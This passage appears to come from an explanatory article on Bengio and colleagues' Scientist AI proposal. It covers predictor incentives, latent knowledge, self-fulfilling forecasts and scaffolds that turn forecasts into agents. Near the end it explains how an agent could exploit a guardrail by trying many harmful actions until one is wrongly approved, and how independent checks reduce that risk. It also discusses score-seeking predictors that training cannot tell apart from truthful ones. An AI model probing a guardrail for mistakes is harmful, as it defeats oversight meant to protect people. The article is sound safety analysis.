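The predictor gains nothing by skipping a question, because the scaffold controls which answers are withheld. People still choose which event counts as harmful and how much weight each question gets in training, with a minimum weight for questions about safety. The guardrail also treats withholding an answer as safe, which would be wrong if people living below the dam needed a warning. Bengio and colleagues say such cases need a separate analysis.

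An oracle scored on accuracy has a reason to acquire computing power, but this training method does not reward the predictor for acquiring any. The builders decide how many sets of explanations it averages over. If the probabilities from different sets have a standard deviation of 0.2, averaging 25 sets leaves a typical sampling error of 0.04, and averaging 100 leaves 0.02. More computing power brings the answer closer to the posterior, but correcting a mistaken posterior takes better data or a better prior. The scaffold can also search for information. If developers train a component to choose the searches, the paper recommends defining success as improving J. That component could then have a reason to seek more computing power, the incentive the predictor was designed to avoid.

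Rounding an answer moves it away from the posterior, so J penalises it much as a proper score does. For an ambiguous question, the design averages the answers under each possible meaning, weighted by how likely each meaning is. Suppose "The mayor will win" has an 80% chance of referring to the final court ruling and a 20% chance of referring to the resolver's early decision. If the probability that she wins is 0.7 under the first meaning and 0.05 under the second, the answer is 0.57. This answer is honest, but the reader would learn more from separate answers to the two questions.

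A predictor without tools cannot tamper with fixed records, but outsiders can still plant false articles. If a planted article is labelled, it becomes a record that a website made a claim, but the predictor still has to infer whether several such claims come from one author. Bengio and colleagues exclude deliberately manipulated data from their argument.

It is harder to establish whether the predictor is optimizing for accuracy. A score-seeking predictor does as well as a truthful one on stored data, so training does not directly select against it. Bengio and colleagues mainly argue that dangerous predictors are rare. They add that the predictor keeps no memory between questions, which would make a long scheme difficult to sustain, and that the Explainer must output its reasons in words people can inspect. They accept that some knowledge may never appear in those words, so the problem of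 eliciting latent knowledge is only partly solved.

### Labelling has requirements but no finished algorithm

The paper sets out what the labelling software must do but doesn't give a complete algorithm. Some labelling decisions look hard. If the software had recorded the suspicious airport reading in Paris as "The temperature was 22 °C", it would have added a falsehood to the data as an observed fact. "The sensor recorded 22 °C" is safer, but applying the same caution to every instrument would leave few direct facts about the world.

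Bengio and colleagues reply that the software should treat records as communication acts by default. Developers, they say, should check suspicious data and make the system abstain more often when labels are unreliable. They rely on latent variables to make up for the shortage of factual records.

The meaning of those variables could also drift. "The dam is leaking" might come to mean "Most sources would say the dam is leaking". Bengio and colleagues expect the variables to keep their intended meaning because they have to explain measurements, translations and contradictory claims all at once. Asked which part of the programme might prove hardest, Bengio named this drift and said he could not completely rule it out. He suggested checking the predictor's use of words against an ordinary language model's. That check would be weak where most sources share a mistake, since the ordinary model may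 have learned it too. The paper also proposes pairs of questions that differ only in whether they ask about a claim or about its truth.

### Outcomes that enter later training data

Suppose the system publishes a 90% forecast of a bank run and the bank fails. Developers must not use this result to adjust or select the current predictor, but they may add it to the data for a later training run. Bengio and colleagues argue that each run uses a fixed set of records, so it never rewards a predictor for influencing what later predictors will learn.

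This answers the objection for a single training run. Over many runs, the process resembles the repeated retraining described earlier, which can settle on a self-fulfilling forecast of either 90% or 10%. The later data also need to include the published forecast, or the next predictor may infer that the bank was weak when in fact the forecast frightened its customers.

A company could also reintroduce selection, even if every training run followed the rule, by keeping only the designs that did best on live questions. The theorem covers a single training process, so the company would have to apply the same ban when choosing among designs.

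### Software that turns forecasts into actions

Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that developers can easily give a predictive model goals through the software around it. For example, a program could prompt the model to predict what a skilled campaigner would do to re-elect the mayor, then carry out those actions. Bengio replies that people control this kind of agency and can avoid it by asking only factual questions, or by not asking what agents would do. Fornasiere and colleagues would impose both restrictions on a public version.

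Someone could still build an agent from a predictor that only answers factual questions. A program could run the question "If the campaign sends this message, will the mayor win?" through the predictor for 1,000 messages and send the one with the highest probability of a win. No question mentions what an agent would do, but the program chooses actions for their results. Its goal is written in code that an auditor can read, which is an advantage over a goal hidden inside a network.

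LawZero also wants to use Scientist AI as a guardrail for other companies' AI agents, which may have goals of their own. If the guardrail wrongly approves one harmful action in 1,000, an agent that tries 1,000 unrelated harmful actions has a 63% chance of getting at least one approved. The safety bound does not cover this, because the agent can look for isolated mistakes and does not need the predictor to make coordinated ones. Bengio says developers will also have to design the agents not to exploit weaknesses in the guardrail.

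*AI Safety* (2026) recommends adding other controls that are at least partly independent of the predictor. If a second check missed one in 100 of the harmful actions that the guardrail approved, the agent's chance of success would fall from 63% to about 1%. If the second check made the same mistakes as the predictor, the chance would stay at 63%.
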